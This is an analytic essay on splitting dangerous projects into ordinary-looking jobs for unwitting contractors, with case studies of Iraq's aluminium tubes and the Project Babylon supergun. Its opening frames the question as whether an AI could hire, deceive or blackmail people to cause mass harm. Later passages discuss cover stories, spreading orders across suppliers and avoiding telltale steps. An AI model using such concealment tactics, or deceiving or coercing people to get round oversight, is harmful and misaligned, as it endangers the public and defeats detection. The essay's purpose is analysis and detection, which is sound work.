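# Which dangerous physical projects can be split into steps that look harmless

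## What does it mean to split a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps?

Almost every large project involves people who see only their own part of it. A foundry casts a housing, a haulier moves a crate, and a clerk books a warehouse, all without needing to know what the finished thing is for. Governments and criminals have built weapons this way, by dividing the work into jobs that look like ordinary trade, giving them to separate firms or individuals, and keeping the purpose private. How much of the work can be split like this depends heavily on the weapon. Some weapons need a material that no ordinary business handles, or a plant too large to overlook, while others consist mostly of goods on open sale.

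Much of the recent interest in the subject comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. People who doubt that AI could do physical damage often point out that software cannot handle physical objects. The usual reply is that it could pay people to do so. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book that an AI could get money and hire people, or steal secrets and blackmail them. Holden Karnofsky makes the same case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and adds that AIs could operate robots remotely. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* includes this ability in its description of powerful AI, which has no body but can order materials and give people directions.

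AI agents already hire people, though on a small scale and mostly for trivial tasks. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people for errands, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Joshua Krook, 2026) quotes an advert on the site from an agent seeking someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club at 19:30 and hand over a cold Pepsi.

The objection fails in its simple form, but a version that is harder to answer survives. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put it well in a comment thread at Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, where one reader had argued that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million virtual workers, and asked how it would build an army. Lee argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed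 world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were making killer robots, and somebody would tell the government. A deserted island would first need a port and an airfield, and people would notice the deliveries. Lee conceded that small secret workshops around the world might make a lot of small arms, but said that a global war takes "big iron".

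This argument is persuasive against the project Lee chose, an army able to defeat the world's governments. Such an army would be very hard to divide into secret steps because it is huge, distinctive and needs a lot of labour. The argument is much weaker against a project that fits into a few rooms or whose parts resemble those of ordinary machinery, and killing thousands of people takes far less than conquering the world. The reply about paid workers therefore works only for projects whose parts look ordinary to the people who make and move them. Whether they do depends on weapons and industry as much as on AI. A human planner with money faces the same problem, so the record of states and smugglers who tried to split projects this way is useful evidence.

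### The terms

A surprise party is harmless but has nearly all the features of such a project. Suppose a woman plans one for her brother. She is the *orchestrator*, the person, group or AI that knows the whole project and hands out its parts. The baker, the owner of the hall and the taxi driver are *contractors*, meaning anyone who does one part for pay, from a machine shop to a courier. The driver is *unwitting*, meaning he does not know what the finished project is for, because he believes the brother is going to a quiet dinner. The quiet dinner is the *cover story*. In a weapons project, the cover story is the civilian purpose that the orchestrator gives a contractor or an official for a job. For example, Iraq ordered the barrel of a giant gun, Project Babylon, as petrochemical pipe.

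It is harder to hide the purpose from the baker. A plain sponge cake could be for anyone, but a cake iced with "Surprise!" and the brother's name reveals the plan to whoever sees it, even if that person knows nothing else about the evening. The icing is a *telltale step*, one that points to the purpose even when seen alone. In the weapons case, a telltale step points to a harmful purpose.

The sister can order sixty meals from six caterers so that each cooks only ten, but sixty guests will still arrive at the same hall, where they will park, sit down and make noise. An *aggregate signature* is a sign like this, which comes from a project's total size and remains however the orchestrator divides the work. In industry, typical examples are the material and energy a project uses and the waste it produces.

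An item is *dual-use* if it has both ordinary civilian uses and a use in a weapon or attack. A lorry is dual-use because it can move furniture or troops. *Mass harm* means that thousands of people or more die or lose vital services. A city losing its water for weeks would qualify, unlike one street losing it for an afternoon. Human extinction is a far larger scale of harm, and evidence that a project could cause mass harm is not evidence that it could cause extinction.

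It is not always clear whether a helper is unwitting. Krook notes that some hired helpers may suspect a crime and choose not to ask, and that courts may treat such wilful ignorance as guilty knowledge. This has mixed effects on detection, because such a person is less likely to report the job than someone who is shocked by it, but more likely to remember it afterwards.

Unwitting help also differs from the help that many AI scenarios assume. The AIs Karnofsky describes mostly recruit allies through promises, deception or threats, and many of those allies would know roughly whom they were serving. Such allies are hard for a stranger to recruit. Lee remarked in another thread at Understanding AI that an AI "starts off with no friends" and that people give in most readily to those they trust. Keeping contractors unwitting is attractive because ordinary jobs require much less trust. A machine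 shop, for example, needs a drawing, a delivery date and payment.

### Innocent steps and unexamined ones

Suppose the sister orders a banner in Hungarian from a printer who reads only English. The printer notices nothing, but the banner is as revealing as the cake, because any Hungarian speaker who saw it would know what it was for. Booking a taxi is different, because even an expert couldn't tell from the booking that someone was planning a party.

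Both steps look harmless and pass without comment, but they call for different responses. If a step is innocent in itself, inspecting it more closely achieves nothing, so an investigator has to look for a pattern across several steps or at the project's total size. One competent person in the right place is enough to catch a step that has merely gone unexamined.

Krook retells an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, that illustrates the same point. A husband poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate part of it and handed the rest to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband, not the wife, of murder. Giving a child an apple is an ordinary act, and the wife had no way of knowing that this one was poisoned.

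A chemical weapons plant can look like an ordinary chemical works to the electrician, the lorry driver and the neighbours, even though the evidence inside its pipes may be close to conclusive. In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding a chemical warfare agent in a sample from a plant would be a clear sign of weapons work, because these agents have almost no civilian uses. It added that inspectors would need considerable access to the plant to be sure of taking the right samples.

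Steps that look innocent individually can also look suspicious together. Lee gives the example of a stranger who asks many employees of one company oddly specific questions. The employees are likely to compare notes, and the company will tell them to stop answering. An orchestrator can reduce this risk by choosing contractors who never meet, but a bank, customs service or platform that handles business from all of them could still notice the pattern.

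### Four points of comparison

A step looks more harmless when its parts and materials are ordinary, and how ordinary they are can vary within a single project. For nuclear weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment found that much of the equipment for making the bomb itself, such as machine tools, was dual-use and widely available, while most methods of producing the nuclear material needed more specialised equipment that was difficult to buy or build. For biological weapons, it found that nearly all the production equipment was dual-use. Dual-use items also differ in how many civilian buyers they have, and a harmful order is much harder to spot among a million buyers than among twelve.

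Whether a step looks harmless depends partly on how ordinary its procedures are. Common ingredients can go into an uncommon process, so a worker who wouldn't question the delivery may question the instructions. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that making nerve agents involves some difficult steps with highly corrosive or reactive materials, and that one of the processes is unusual in civilian industry. Procedures also include any testing the finished device needs, which parts suppliers never see, and assembly, where the people present have the best view of the whole project.

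How well splitting hides a project depends partly on the project's total size, because splitting makes each order smaller without reducing the total. If a project needs 1,000 identical components and spreads them over 50 workshops, each workshop makes 20, which may look like a routine batch. The project still uses the metal for 1,000 components, and it now generates 50 sets of drawings, invoices and deliveries instead of one. So a small project can gain a lot from splitting, while a very large one may only replace a conspicuous order with a conspicuous pattern of smaller ones. Lee's island is an extreme case, since everything sent there arrives at one place that used to receive nothing.

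A project is harder to disguise if an unavoidable step has no civilian explanation. If the orchestrator can avoid the telltale step, it is no obstacle, though avoiding it usually has drawbacks. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a secret chemical programme might have to give up some of the simplest production routes because inspectors know them, and that buying from many suppliers to escape notice could make the plant more dangerous for its workers and neighbours.

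A step that is impossible to hide can still have an innocent explanation. Other countries can readily see a ballistic missile test, but governments also launch civilian space rockets, which they proudly advertise and which supply much of the same technology. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many legitimate chemical plants could make a chemical weapons agent, so "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability". It said that the mere existence of a nuclear plant kept from international inspectors, however, would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme if the country had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The agency allowed an exception for military uses such as submarine propulsion.

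Averaging these four points into a score would be misleading. If a project has ninety-nine ordinary parts and one that only a weapon requires, whether it stays hidden depends on whether someone who can recognise that part sees it. A project made entirely of ordinary parts and procedures can still be too large to look harmless.

### Gas centrifuges and fissile material

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction far more readily than the heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Operators convert the uranium into a gaseous compound and feed it into a thin cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas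 so little, an enrichment plant connects thousands of them, each passing its richer gas on to the next.

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron splits an atom of this material, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Centrifuges can produce the enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so reactors make it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel. A bomb also needs a minimum quantity, the critical mass, and has to bring it together quickly and precisely. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a nuclear weapon that falls short of this produces no yield at all, whereas the lethality of chemical and biological weapons is roughly proportional to the amount dispersed. A workshop that makes one centrifuge component has a piece of precisely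 machined metal that might belong to many machines, but a private buyer found with a bomb's worth of fissile material would have no plausible cover story.

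## When does a single step reveal what it is for?

Few steps reveal their purpose as clearly as acquiring a private stock of highly enriched uranium. More often, a machine shop receives a slightly odd order, such as one for an everyday part in an unusually strong metal, and the owner has to decide how worried to be. That depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common harmful orders are among all orders of the same kind. It also depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the odd feature is in harmful orders than in innocent ones.

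### Four odd features, seen together or apart

Suppose that in some trade one order in 100,000 is for a weapon, and that a certain odd feature appears in every weapon order and in a tenth of the innocent ones. Among a million orders, the feature would appear in ten weapon orders and about 100,000 innocent ones. If a shop owner notices the feature in an order, the chance that the order is for a weapon is therefore about 1 in 10,000. That is ten times higher than for an order picked at random, but the order is still almost certainly innocent.

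Now suppose there are four such features and one person sees them all. If the features are independent among innocent orders, each one rules out nine-tenths of the innocent orders that remain.

| Odd features seen | Weapon orders that fit | Innocent orders that fit | Chance of a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
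| 3 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 10 | about 100 | about 9% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of a weapon start at 1 to 99,999, and each feature multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. Four features with a ratio of 10 each raise the odds to 10,000 to 99,999, a probability of about 9%.

Suppose instead that the orchestrator divides the work among four shops, so that each owner sees one odd feature. Each owner puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, which is right given what he or she knows. The four features are as odd as before and together would still justify a figure of 9%, but no single person sees them all. A bank or customs office that deals with all four shops can put the evidence back together only if it can tell that the four orders belong to one project. Otherwise, if each shop's trade is as large as the invented one, it has four odd orders among some 400,000.

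The arithmetic also lets us define a "telltale step" more exactly. At this base rate, a single feature must be more than 100,000 times as common in weapon orders as in other orders to make a weapon more likely than not. Very few ordinary oddities come close to that ratio. Separating the observers does not hide a feature that strong.

The 9% figure holds only if the features occur independently in innocent orders, and often they don't. A nervous engineer copying someone else's design may ask for a strong alloy, tight dimensions, a flawless finish and careful packing, all out of caution. If innocent customers who ask for one of these always ask for the other three, the extra features add no evidence and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. If each further feature appears in 80% of the innocent orders that already have the earlier ones, about 51,000 innocent orders have all four, and the chance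 is roughly 1 in 5,000. An investigator who multiplied the ratios anyway would report a figure more than 400 times too high. Assuming independence can also make the figure too low, since two features that are common separately may hardly ever occur together in honest trade.

Opinions need the same care. Four experts who have all read the same memo may be worth little more than one.

### Mismatch with the cover story

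Whether a feature is odd depends on what the customer says the order is for. Sixty meals are normal for a wedding but strange for the quiet dinner that the sister described to her taxi driver. In industry, one common mismatch is a specification that exceeds what the stated use needs. For example, a garden furniture company might order aluminium tubes for chair legs and insist that their diameter be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. This would be odd because chairs don't need that precision and it costs extra. The same order would look routine from a maker of hydraulic cylinders, because many innocent cylinder makers would place it and hardly any innocent chair makers would.

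An orchestrator can therefore make a step less revealing by claiming a more demanding civilian use. But demanding uses tend to have fewer customers, and a supplier who knows the trade may ask questions an impostor can't answer. Purchases can also fail to match the claimed use because something is missing, as when a furniture company buys thousands of chair legs and no seats.

A mismatch between an order and its stated use is weaker evidence than it first appears. The likelihood ratio compares how often innocent customers would place such an order with how often weapon makers would. Showing that a tube is too good for a chair only suggests that few innocent customers would order it. If the tube would also make a poor weapon part, the likeliest explanation may still be a chair maker with unusually high standards. Several US intelligence agencies overlooked roughly this point when they assessed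 a batch of Iraqi tubes.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they could have nuclear uses. That June, Jordanian authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000. A strong, light tube can serve as the spinning rotor of a gas centrifuge or as the body of a small rocket.

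The fullest account of the argument that followed comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*. On 10 April 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were barely wide enough for a practical centrifuge. They had seen no sign that Iraq was buying the other parts a plant of that size would need. They also thought Iraq's haggling with several suppliers looked more like an ordinary military purchase.

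At that point the Energy analysts could not name an Iraqi product that the tubes fitted, but within a month they had found one, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq built at a state factory called Nasser. Iraq had 160,000 tubes for these rockets in 1989, and still had more than 66,000 in 1996, when it declared them to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those in the new order. This discovery should have changed the base rate that analysts used. Of the strong aluminium tubes that a government might secretly buy, a fair number might be for centrifuges, but Iraq's known stocks of this particular tube were for rockets.

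The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency held to the centrifuge explanation. They argued that the tubes did not fit the cover story because their alloy, precision and price went far beyond what a rocket needed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to know about conventional weapons, supported them by judging the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket bodies. In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, most of the agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was reviving its nuclear programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented about the tubes.

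The CIA's best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was their precision. Pentagon rocket engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were perfectly usable in rockets, though more precise than necessary, and that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for too much precision. The tubes were also less precise than the rotors in Iraq's own centrifuge drawings from before the 1991 Gulf War. In early 2003, IAEA inspectors found that an Iraqi ministry had demanded better rockets without a major redesign. The factory already had the other parts, so its engineer tightened the specification of the tubes. The inspectors matched the paperwork approving each change to a later request to suppliers.

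Other supposed signs of a centrifuge programme were weak evidence because they would also be likely in a rocket programme. Iraq had used intermediaries to hide that it was the buyer, but it would have had to do this for any banned import. CIA analysts who followed Iraqi trade told the committee that Iraq also used front companies to buy everyday goods it was allowed to import. The Estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted an Energy analyst $19.27 a tube for similar tubes without the tight tolerances.

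Some evidence counted against the tubes being meant for centrifuges. The committee noted that 32,000 rotors would need 64,000 end caps and tens of thousands of bearings, and it received no intelligence that Iraq was looking for any. Iraq also wanted a protective coating on the tubes, which Energy Department analysts considered unnecessary and possibly troublesome in a centrifuge. The IAEA learned that Iraq had lost thousands of uncoated rocket tubes to corrosion after storing them outdoors.

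The agreement among analysts who doubted that the tubes were for rockets was also weaker evidence than it looked, because their opinions were not independent. Much of it came from the Army centre's ignorance about rockets. President George W. Bush had appointed the Robb-Silberman commission to explain the failure of intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Its *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, found that the centre's support made CIA analysts more confident in their own view, although the centre's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. In September 2002 the CIA asked outside contractors for another opinion and gave them a file that included the centre's analysis. The contractors did not discuss the file with the Energy Department, and they delivered a paper supporting the CIA a day later.

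The CIA also paid for tests in which contractors spun the tubes at high speed. A corrected report showed that only one of 31 tests reached the target speed without apparent damage to the tube. When Senate staff asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst why the agency had not consulted the Energy Department, the analyst said they were "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

Iraq always said that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA and the Army centre called this a cover story, and the commission's *Case Study* criticises them for a theory that almost nothing could disprove, since they treated even contrary facts as signs of deception. Iraq would have said "rockets" if it was making rockets, and probably also if it was hiding centrifuges, so the statement alone deserved little weight. The match with the tubes from 1996 deserved much more, because anyone could check it with a ruler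 and a laboratory test. If the match was part of a deception, Iraq had chosen an awkward size of centrifuge to fit an old rocket. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, told investigators after the war that such a cover story would not have helped much, because Iraq had trouble importing anything at all.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious. Shortly before the Gulf War, US intelligence had expected no Iraqi nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and it then discovered a programme far larger than any agency had suspected. The commission accepted that this history justified the hypothesis of a hidden programme. In terms of the invented example, it justified a higher base rate, but it did not make the tubes any better suited to centrifuges. The commission thought that analysts had come to presume the hypothesis was true. In early September 2002, for example,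 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. According to the commission, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, however, told the Senate committee that two attempts to get data on the Medusa had failed.

Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* places more of the blame on technical incompetence, including simple numerical mistakes. The CIA certainly made some. In July 2001 it reported that the tubes matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, although their walls were more than three times too thick. Energy Department analysts pointed out this error repeatedly over the following year, but the CIA went on making it, which suggests the commission was right that poor arithmetic was not the only cause.

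After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Iraq's rocket makers had used less exact tubes in the past and accepted some again just before the war, so it was not obvious why they had asked for more exact ones. The Survey Group attributed the request largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

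Both official inquiries concluded that the agencies could have reached the right answer before the war. The Senate committee found that the information the agencies already had indicated the tubes were for rockets, and the commission said the question was largely technical and the facts were "known or knowable". The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. The commission considered that position flawed as well.

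### The cost of false alarms

The tubes became part of the public case for war. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes Bush telling the United Nations in September 2002 that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* recounts that Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the charge to the Security Council in February 2003. The tubes were one of several arguments for the invasion, which might well have happened without them. But they still show, as does the American bombing of the al-Shifa factory in Sudan in 1998, how much harm a false alarm can do once a government acts on it.

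Most false alarms do far less harm than a war, but there are many of them. In the invented trade, an agency that examined every order with one odd feature would open about 100,000 files for every million orders, and ten would concern weapons. At an hour a file, this would take one person about 55 years of full-time work. If the agency could see all four independent features, it would open about 110 files and find the same ten weapon orders in three weeks. A supplier who refused every order with one odd feature would turn away a tenth of its honest customers. Those customers would go to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and the weapon maker presumably would too.

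Acting on a very small chance can still be sensible if the action is cheap. Suppose a proper enquiry about an odd order costs £100, and 1 in 10,000 such orders is for a weapon. Finding one weapon order would then cost about £1 million, which is well worth paying if that weapon could kill thousands of people. But the supplier pays for the enquiries and loses the customers they annoy, while the benefit goes to everyone else. A supplier acting purely in its own interest will therefore make fewer enquiries than the public would want.

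More drastic measures need much better evidence. If the chance that a part is for a dangerous project is 1 in 10,000, it may be reasonable to telephone and ask what it is for, but a police raid would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. Seizing the Iraqi tubes was easy to justify, since Iraq was not allowed to import them even for rockets. Before treating the tubes as proof of a nuclear programme, the agencies needed to compare the rocket and nuclear explanations properly.

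An agency that lowers its threshold for suspicion catches more harmful orders, but it also flags more harmless ones, such as those from fussy engineers, those based on copied drawings, and those from secretive but legal businesses. Staff who have seen thousands of false alarms have good reason to take the next one lightly. Combining more facts about the same customer, including small purchases over time, can reduce false alarms without letting more weapon orders through. That requires someone to collect the facts in one place, which an orchestrator who divides the work is trying to prevent.

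## How did Iraq order a giant gun as petrochemical pipe?

In the summer of 1988, two steel companies asked Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), within a few weeks of each other, whether they needed licences to export large steel tubes. Both enquiries concerned the same customer, so the DTI had a chance to connect them, but officials told both companies that they didn't need licences. The tubes were sections of gun barrel for Iraq. Most of them had left Britain by the time customs officers stopped the last eight on a dock in April 1990.

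### The designer, the guns and the orders

The guns were the idea of Gerald Bull, a Canadian-born ballistics scientist who had worked on very large guns for Canadian and American projects in the 1960s. After those projects ended, Bull continued the work and set up a private company, the Space Research Corporation (SRC), to pay for it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein's Failed "Supergun"*. SRC illegally sold howitzer technology and more than 50,000 shells to South Africa in the late 1970s, and Bull served six months in prison. Iraq first contacted him in 1981, and in 1988 it gave him $25 million to start Project Babylon.

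According to Astronautix's *Babylon Gun*, the contract covered two full-sized guns with a bore of 1,000 millimetres and a 350-millimetre prototype. The Federation of American Scientists gives the large gun a barrel length of 512 feet (about 156 metres) and a range of 1,000 kilometres. Bull planned to build the barrel in segments, which suited the disguise because one segment of such a wide barrel looks much like industrial pipe.

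SRC worked from Brussels and ordered different parts from different firms. Walter Somers, a forge at Halesowen in the English Midlands, made barrel tubes for the small gun, and Sheffield Forgemasters made them for the large one. Hansard (1992), the official report of Parliament, records a question in which an MP named a Swiss firm, Von Roll, in connection with the recoil systems and breechblocks. Hansard (1990) records Lord Bonham-Carter telling the House of Lords that in September 1989 a British company, Astra, had come across contracts for a giant gun's propellant and boosters. If both speakers were right, neither steelmaker had to make the breech, the recoil system or the propellant, which would have been hard to explain as parts for a chemical works.

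The cover story was plausible. Peter Lilley, who became trade secretary in July 1990, told MPs that the orders used the number of a genuine Iraqi petrochemical project, PC2 (Hansard, 13 December 1990). The British government's export service had been promoting real orders for PC2, so an official who checked would have found that the project existed. Sheffield Forgemasters understood that its tubes were for "the polymerisation of polyethylene", which means making a common plastic from a gas. This happens at very high pressure, which would explain why the customer wanted such strong tubes.

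### What the firms noticed and what officials replied

On 18 April 1990, Nicholas Ridley, Lilley's predecessor, told the Commons when the companies had made their enquiries. According to Hansard, Walter Somers asked in June 1988 whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to SRC in Belgium. Sheffield Forgemasters asked in July about the polyethylene tubes for Iraq, and Walter Somers enquired again in August, this time about that contract. The DTI decided each time that no licence was necessary.

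Walter Somers had doubts about the customer from the start. The best evidence is a note dated 5 July 1988, which the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, found in its files nearly five years later. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* includes it in extracts from the official inquiry. According to the note, SRC had asked a firm for two steel tubes, 6 and 12 metres long, without explaining who would use them or for what. The firm became suspicious, partly for that reason, and told the Defence Intelligence Staff.

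The steel was another sign. According to Hansard for 17 December 1990, Lilley said he understood that a change in its specification had led Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, to approach the DTI on behalf of Walter Somers. In an April 1990 telegram, the US Embassy in London described Miller's complaint as a mismatch between the specifications and the stated use. Such mismatches are often innocent, but this one was raised by a forging company that knew what its petrochemical customers usually wanted.

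Walter Somers also reported an approach about aiming equipment. A chemical plant has no reason to aim its pipes, so of the steps the DTI knew about, this one came closest to revealing the gun. Officials told the firm that they would not license such equipment, but Lilley said they then took no further action "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders". Yet the same firm had earlier asked about tubes for a company of gun designers.

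Miller told the Commons that he had offered the government a choice: Walter Somers could withdraw from the contract, fulfil it and let the authorities trace the goods, or simply carry on. He said he made this offer to the DTI, the Ministry of Defence and, he believed, a third agency, and repeated it a year later. Tracing would have suited everyone except SRC, because Walter Somers would have kept its order and the government would have learned where the tubes were going.

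The DTI asked the Ministry of Defence about the Walter Somers tubes. A defence minister explained in Hansard (1992) that the ministry talked to the company, concluded that the tubes were almost certainly pressure vessels, and replied that it could establish no military application. But in the Security Service note, Bill Weir, a scientific officer at the ministry, lists the likely uses as pressure vessels, gun barrels or, less probably, something in the nuclear industry. If the note is accurate, a government expert had correctly suggested gun barrels within weeks of the first enquiry, but the people who decided on licences were never told.

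The licensing rules made the gun easier to miss. Lord Strathclyde, defending the DTI in the Lords, said that the need for a licence "depends on the item and not necessarily on the end user", and that SRC also had purely civil business. On that approach, SRC's reputation was no reason to treat a tube differently. The DTI inspected goods only when an exporter or Customs asked it to, and otherwise relied on what exporters were legally obliged to disclose. It had drawings from both firms but, according to another of Lilley's answers in Hansard, never saw the Forgemasters contract.

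### How the project came to light

Parts for the gun began leaving Britain in early 1989. Intelligence agencies had learned of an Iraqi long-range gun by that September. On 5 December the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) mentioned it in a weekly digest sent to the prime minister's office, with nothing about British companies. Lord Waddington, speaking for the government in Hansard (1992), said that a clear link between the gun and the British tubes emerged only in late March 1990.

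David James, the chairman of Walter Somers's former parent company, claimed much of the credit for finding that link. Connett (1993), in *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'*, reports his evidence to the official inquiry. On a routine visit to the factory, James noticed three odd pipes, one with what he called a "thumping great muzzle". The managing director told him it was for an Iraqi petrochemical plant and that the authorities had cleared it. James made further enquiries anyway, then telephoned MI6.

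James's sketches disappointed MI6's artillery expert because they showed only the small gun. European agencies had spent about a year looking for a much larger one after a tip from Israeli intelligence. James said he then learned through banking contacts that Sheffield Forgemasters was making the large tubes. He had kept all this from an earlier parliamentary committee, partly, he said, out of fear for his safety, so his story deserves some caution. Still, it shows how the DTI's clearance could help SRC, because the managing director used it to reassure the next person who became suspicious.

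A gunman killed Bull in Brussels on 22 March 1990 (South China Morning Post, *The supergun that never was*). On 10 April, customs officers at Teesport, in north-east England, detained eight large tubes bound for Iraq. Ministry of Defence experts examined the tubes and concluded that they belonged to a gun far bigger than any they knew of.

Gordon Brown, then Labour's trade spokesman, said that 44 tubes had already gone, and ministers did not dispute the number. It matches a photograph caption from the United Nations (1991), which lists 52 planned tubes, eight of which were never shipped. The caption treats all 52 as sections of one gun, but Astronautix describes a contract for two large guns, so it is unclear how close Iraq came to having a complete barrel. Strathclyde said that the Iraqis could not complete the design without the eight missing tubes.

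### The lorry driver

Some parts were already on the road to Iraq. Paul Ashwell, a haulier from Northampton, had collected a 35-tonne tube from Sheffield Forgemasters to take to eastern Turkey. Commercial Motor's *Rough Just* (1990) explains that he was a subcontractor of a subcontractor, and that the tube was much like his other oversized loads. Greek officials stopped it at Patras. Ashwell believed there was a problem with the paperwork and flew home. He returned to Greece after his contractor told him he would probably have to bring the load back. The Greek authorities then jailed him on suspicion of importing arms.

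The British government insisted that Ashwell was innocent. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that a customs investigator had gone to Patras to tell the magistrate that Ashwell had not knowingly committed an offence (Hansard, 23 April 1990). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, raised the case with her Greek counterpart five days later (Hansard, *Mr Paul Ashwell*, 1990). A court released Ashwell on bail in May but made him stay in Greece and report to the police every five days (Commercial Motor, *Ashwell waits for Greek trial date*, 1990).

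Ashwell is the clearest example of an unwitting contractor in the affair. Another international driver told Commercial Motor's *UK trucker jailed* (1990) that drivers know what they are carrying only from the paperwork. Looking harder at the tube would hardly have helped a driver used to moving large pieces of steel. But unwitting contractors stop being useful once they learn the truth. Davies Turner, the freight company that arranged the transport, said it stopped a fifth load when it realised the goods might not be for a petrochemical plant. An orchestrator who relies on such contractors can therefore lose many of them at once when a single shipment makes the news.

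### The Scott inquiry

Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, investigated British exports to Iraq at the government's request and published his report in February 1996. He gave 151 pages to the supergun, which he called "an almost unbelievable concept". He found that the warnings of 1988 were real and that officials had handled them badly, in a way that "went further than mere muddle".

Much of the trouble came from poor records. The DTI did not write down what Miller and Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers had told it, or the advice it gave the firm in June and July 1988. It and the Ministry of Defence also kept inadequate records of their own discussions. SRC had divided the work between Walter Somers and Forgemasters, which were about 80 miles apart. Because of the poor records, the DTI had no single file covering both orders, and its licensing staff could not see that they were connected.

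Government departments already had the Restricted Enforcement Unit for sharing information about suspicious exports. Scott found that the Ministry of Defence, the DTI and the Security Service all failed to use the existing system in the summer of 1988. If the ministry had decided that the tubes might be gun barrels, he wrote, keeping this from the unit and the DTI was a serious omission. He made the same criticism of SIS, one of whose officers insisted that the agency had held similar information in June 1988. Scott also reported a more general problem. At times the relevant official in the DTI's licensing unit could not read intelligence reports because his security clearance had not come through, according to The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996).

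Scott concluded that some officials had information before October 1989 suggesting that the Walter Somers tubes were probably for artillery. He found no evidence that they then imagined anything like the project that eventually emerged. But they did suspect an unusual Iraqi long-range gun, and he thought they should have told Parliament of that suspicion.

Ministers understated to Parliament how long the government had known about the project. Ridley said in April 1990 that the government had "recently" become aware of it, although SIS had known for at least seven months. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) lists Scott's finding that the word was chosen deliberately and was likely to mislead. Lilley told MPs that the DTI first learned of the military implications in April 1990. Scott said an accurate answer would have admitted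 that the department knew of "possible military implications" in June 1988. Lilley's explanation of why nobody followed up the aiming equipment may also deserve some scepticism.

In its own summary, *The Scott Report*, the government accepted that departments had distributed intelligence badly in the 1980s and said it had since improved its procedures.

### What UN inspectors found

Iraq denied having superguns until July 1991, when it admitted the project to the United Nations after its defeat in the Gulf War. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Releases Iraqi 'Supergun' Photos; Device to Be Destroyed* reports that Iraq admitted to having a gun with a 14-inch bore and a 170-foot barrel. Inspectors found it that August on a hillside at Jabal Hamrayn, north of Baghdad. A British defence minister said in Hansard (1991) that the gun's barrel tubes and seals were probably British.

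A US military team helped dismantle the gun in October. The team's record, published by GulfLINK (1997), describes a large concrete foundation and a single test projectile, and includes Iraqi officials' statement that they had fired the gun only once. Astronautix mentions several earlier tests with lead projectiles while the gun lay flat, so the officials may have meant only the hillside position. Because it was fixed to the hill, the gun could fire in only one direction.

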